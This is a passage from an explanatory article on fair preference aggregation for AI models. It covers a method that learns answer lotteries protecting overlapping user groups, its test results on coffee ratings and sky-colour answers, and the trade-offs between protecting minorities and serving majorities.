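2. Show them two responses and record their choice.
3. For each of their groups, shift the lottery towards the winner and away from the loser, and increase the group's weight if its lottery favoured the winner more than the mix did.

After training, a new user gets the average of the mixes that the method would have used for someone in the same groups.

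With enough votes, no fixed lottery can be much more popular within any group than the answers its members receive. If votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the limit on distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole public then also holds for each group. The limit is much tighter if a group's members share a favourite, because the method will find it. If group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the worst case doesn't improve. The method needs more votes in total when groups are smaller, but the number grows only slowly as groups are added.

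The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one vote per person. The six overlapping groups were everybody and groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. A second test used ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which an AI model produced while playing 16 personas. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst:

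| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Different lotteries for different groups | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The new method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single lottery for the worst-off group would have given its members 28% more utility. With coffee, both methods that learned one lottery for everyone did worse by this measure than serving the coffees at random. They raised average utility in the population but lowered it in several groups. The new method did only slightly better than random. Two of the answers about the sky were factually wrong, which partly explains why picking at random did so badly there.

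These results probably show the method at its best. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement, after looking at a tenth of the ratings, and deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average. Every lottery also had to stay fairly close to an even split, and the 1.08 is measured against the best lottery under that restriction. The method still did better when the simulated votes were noisier. With a β of 4, the worst group's distortion for coffee was 1.09, compared with 1.27 for Nash learning.

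### Who defines the groups?

Group-specific answers and worst-group training both need a list of groups, and the list can leave out the people who most need protection. Carroll and colleagues' privacy-centred and safety-conscious types didn't correspond to age or gender, so a developer who protected only demographic groups could miss them. Estimating hidden groups from the votes avoids this problem but needs several votes per person.

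How people are divided into groups can also change the result. Suppose the software in the Polis example splits the larger group into two halves with identical views. The product for the first rule becomes 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.45, or 0.36, and for the second it becomes 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.27. The first rule now wins, although nobody has changed their vote.

Local stability and population-proportional alignment don't need such a list, because any set of people who share a preference can count as a group. However, Kim and colleagues' method considers only each person's favourite, so it can't distinguish a minority that would happily accept the majority's choice from one that would find it unbearable.

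If an assistant gives different answers to different groups, it also needs information about which groups a user belongs to. People may not want to share their age or politics with a chatbot, and many won't have the typical tastes of their group. Letting users choose their own settings avoids both problems, but it only helps people who know the settings exist.

### What the majority gives up

On a leaderboard, protecting a minority harms the majority very little. Moving F to second place in the first public only pushes B, C, D and E down one place each, and the 60% who prefer A still find it at the top. Giving each group its own answers can leave the majority no worse off, provided that people care only about the answers they get themselves.

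With a lottery, the majority gives up more. In the home-remedies example, proportional sharing gives a warning 40% of the time to people who don't want one. It also withholds a warning 60% of the time from people who do. If the warning prevents serious harm, both groups might be better off with a fixed rule, even one they would have voted against.

Some policies have to be the same for everyone because they affect other people. A self-driving car's owner can't reasonably choose whom it endangers, since pedestrians have no say in the owner's settings. Rules about helping users make weapons mainly protect people who aren't part of the conversation. A factual question also has the same correct answer for every group, regardless of which answer its members prefer.

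In such cases, no outcome will satisfy everyone. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest treating the lack of a clear winner as a sign that people need to discuss the options further. Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion alongside voting, and doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile people with conflicting values.
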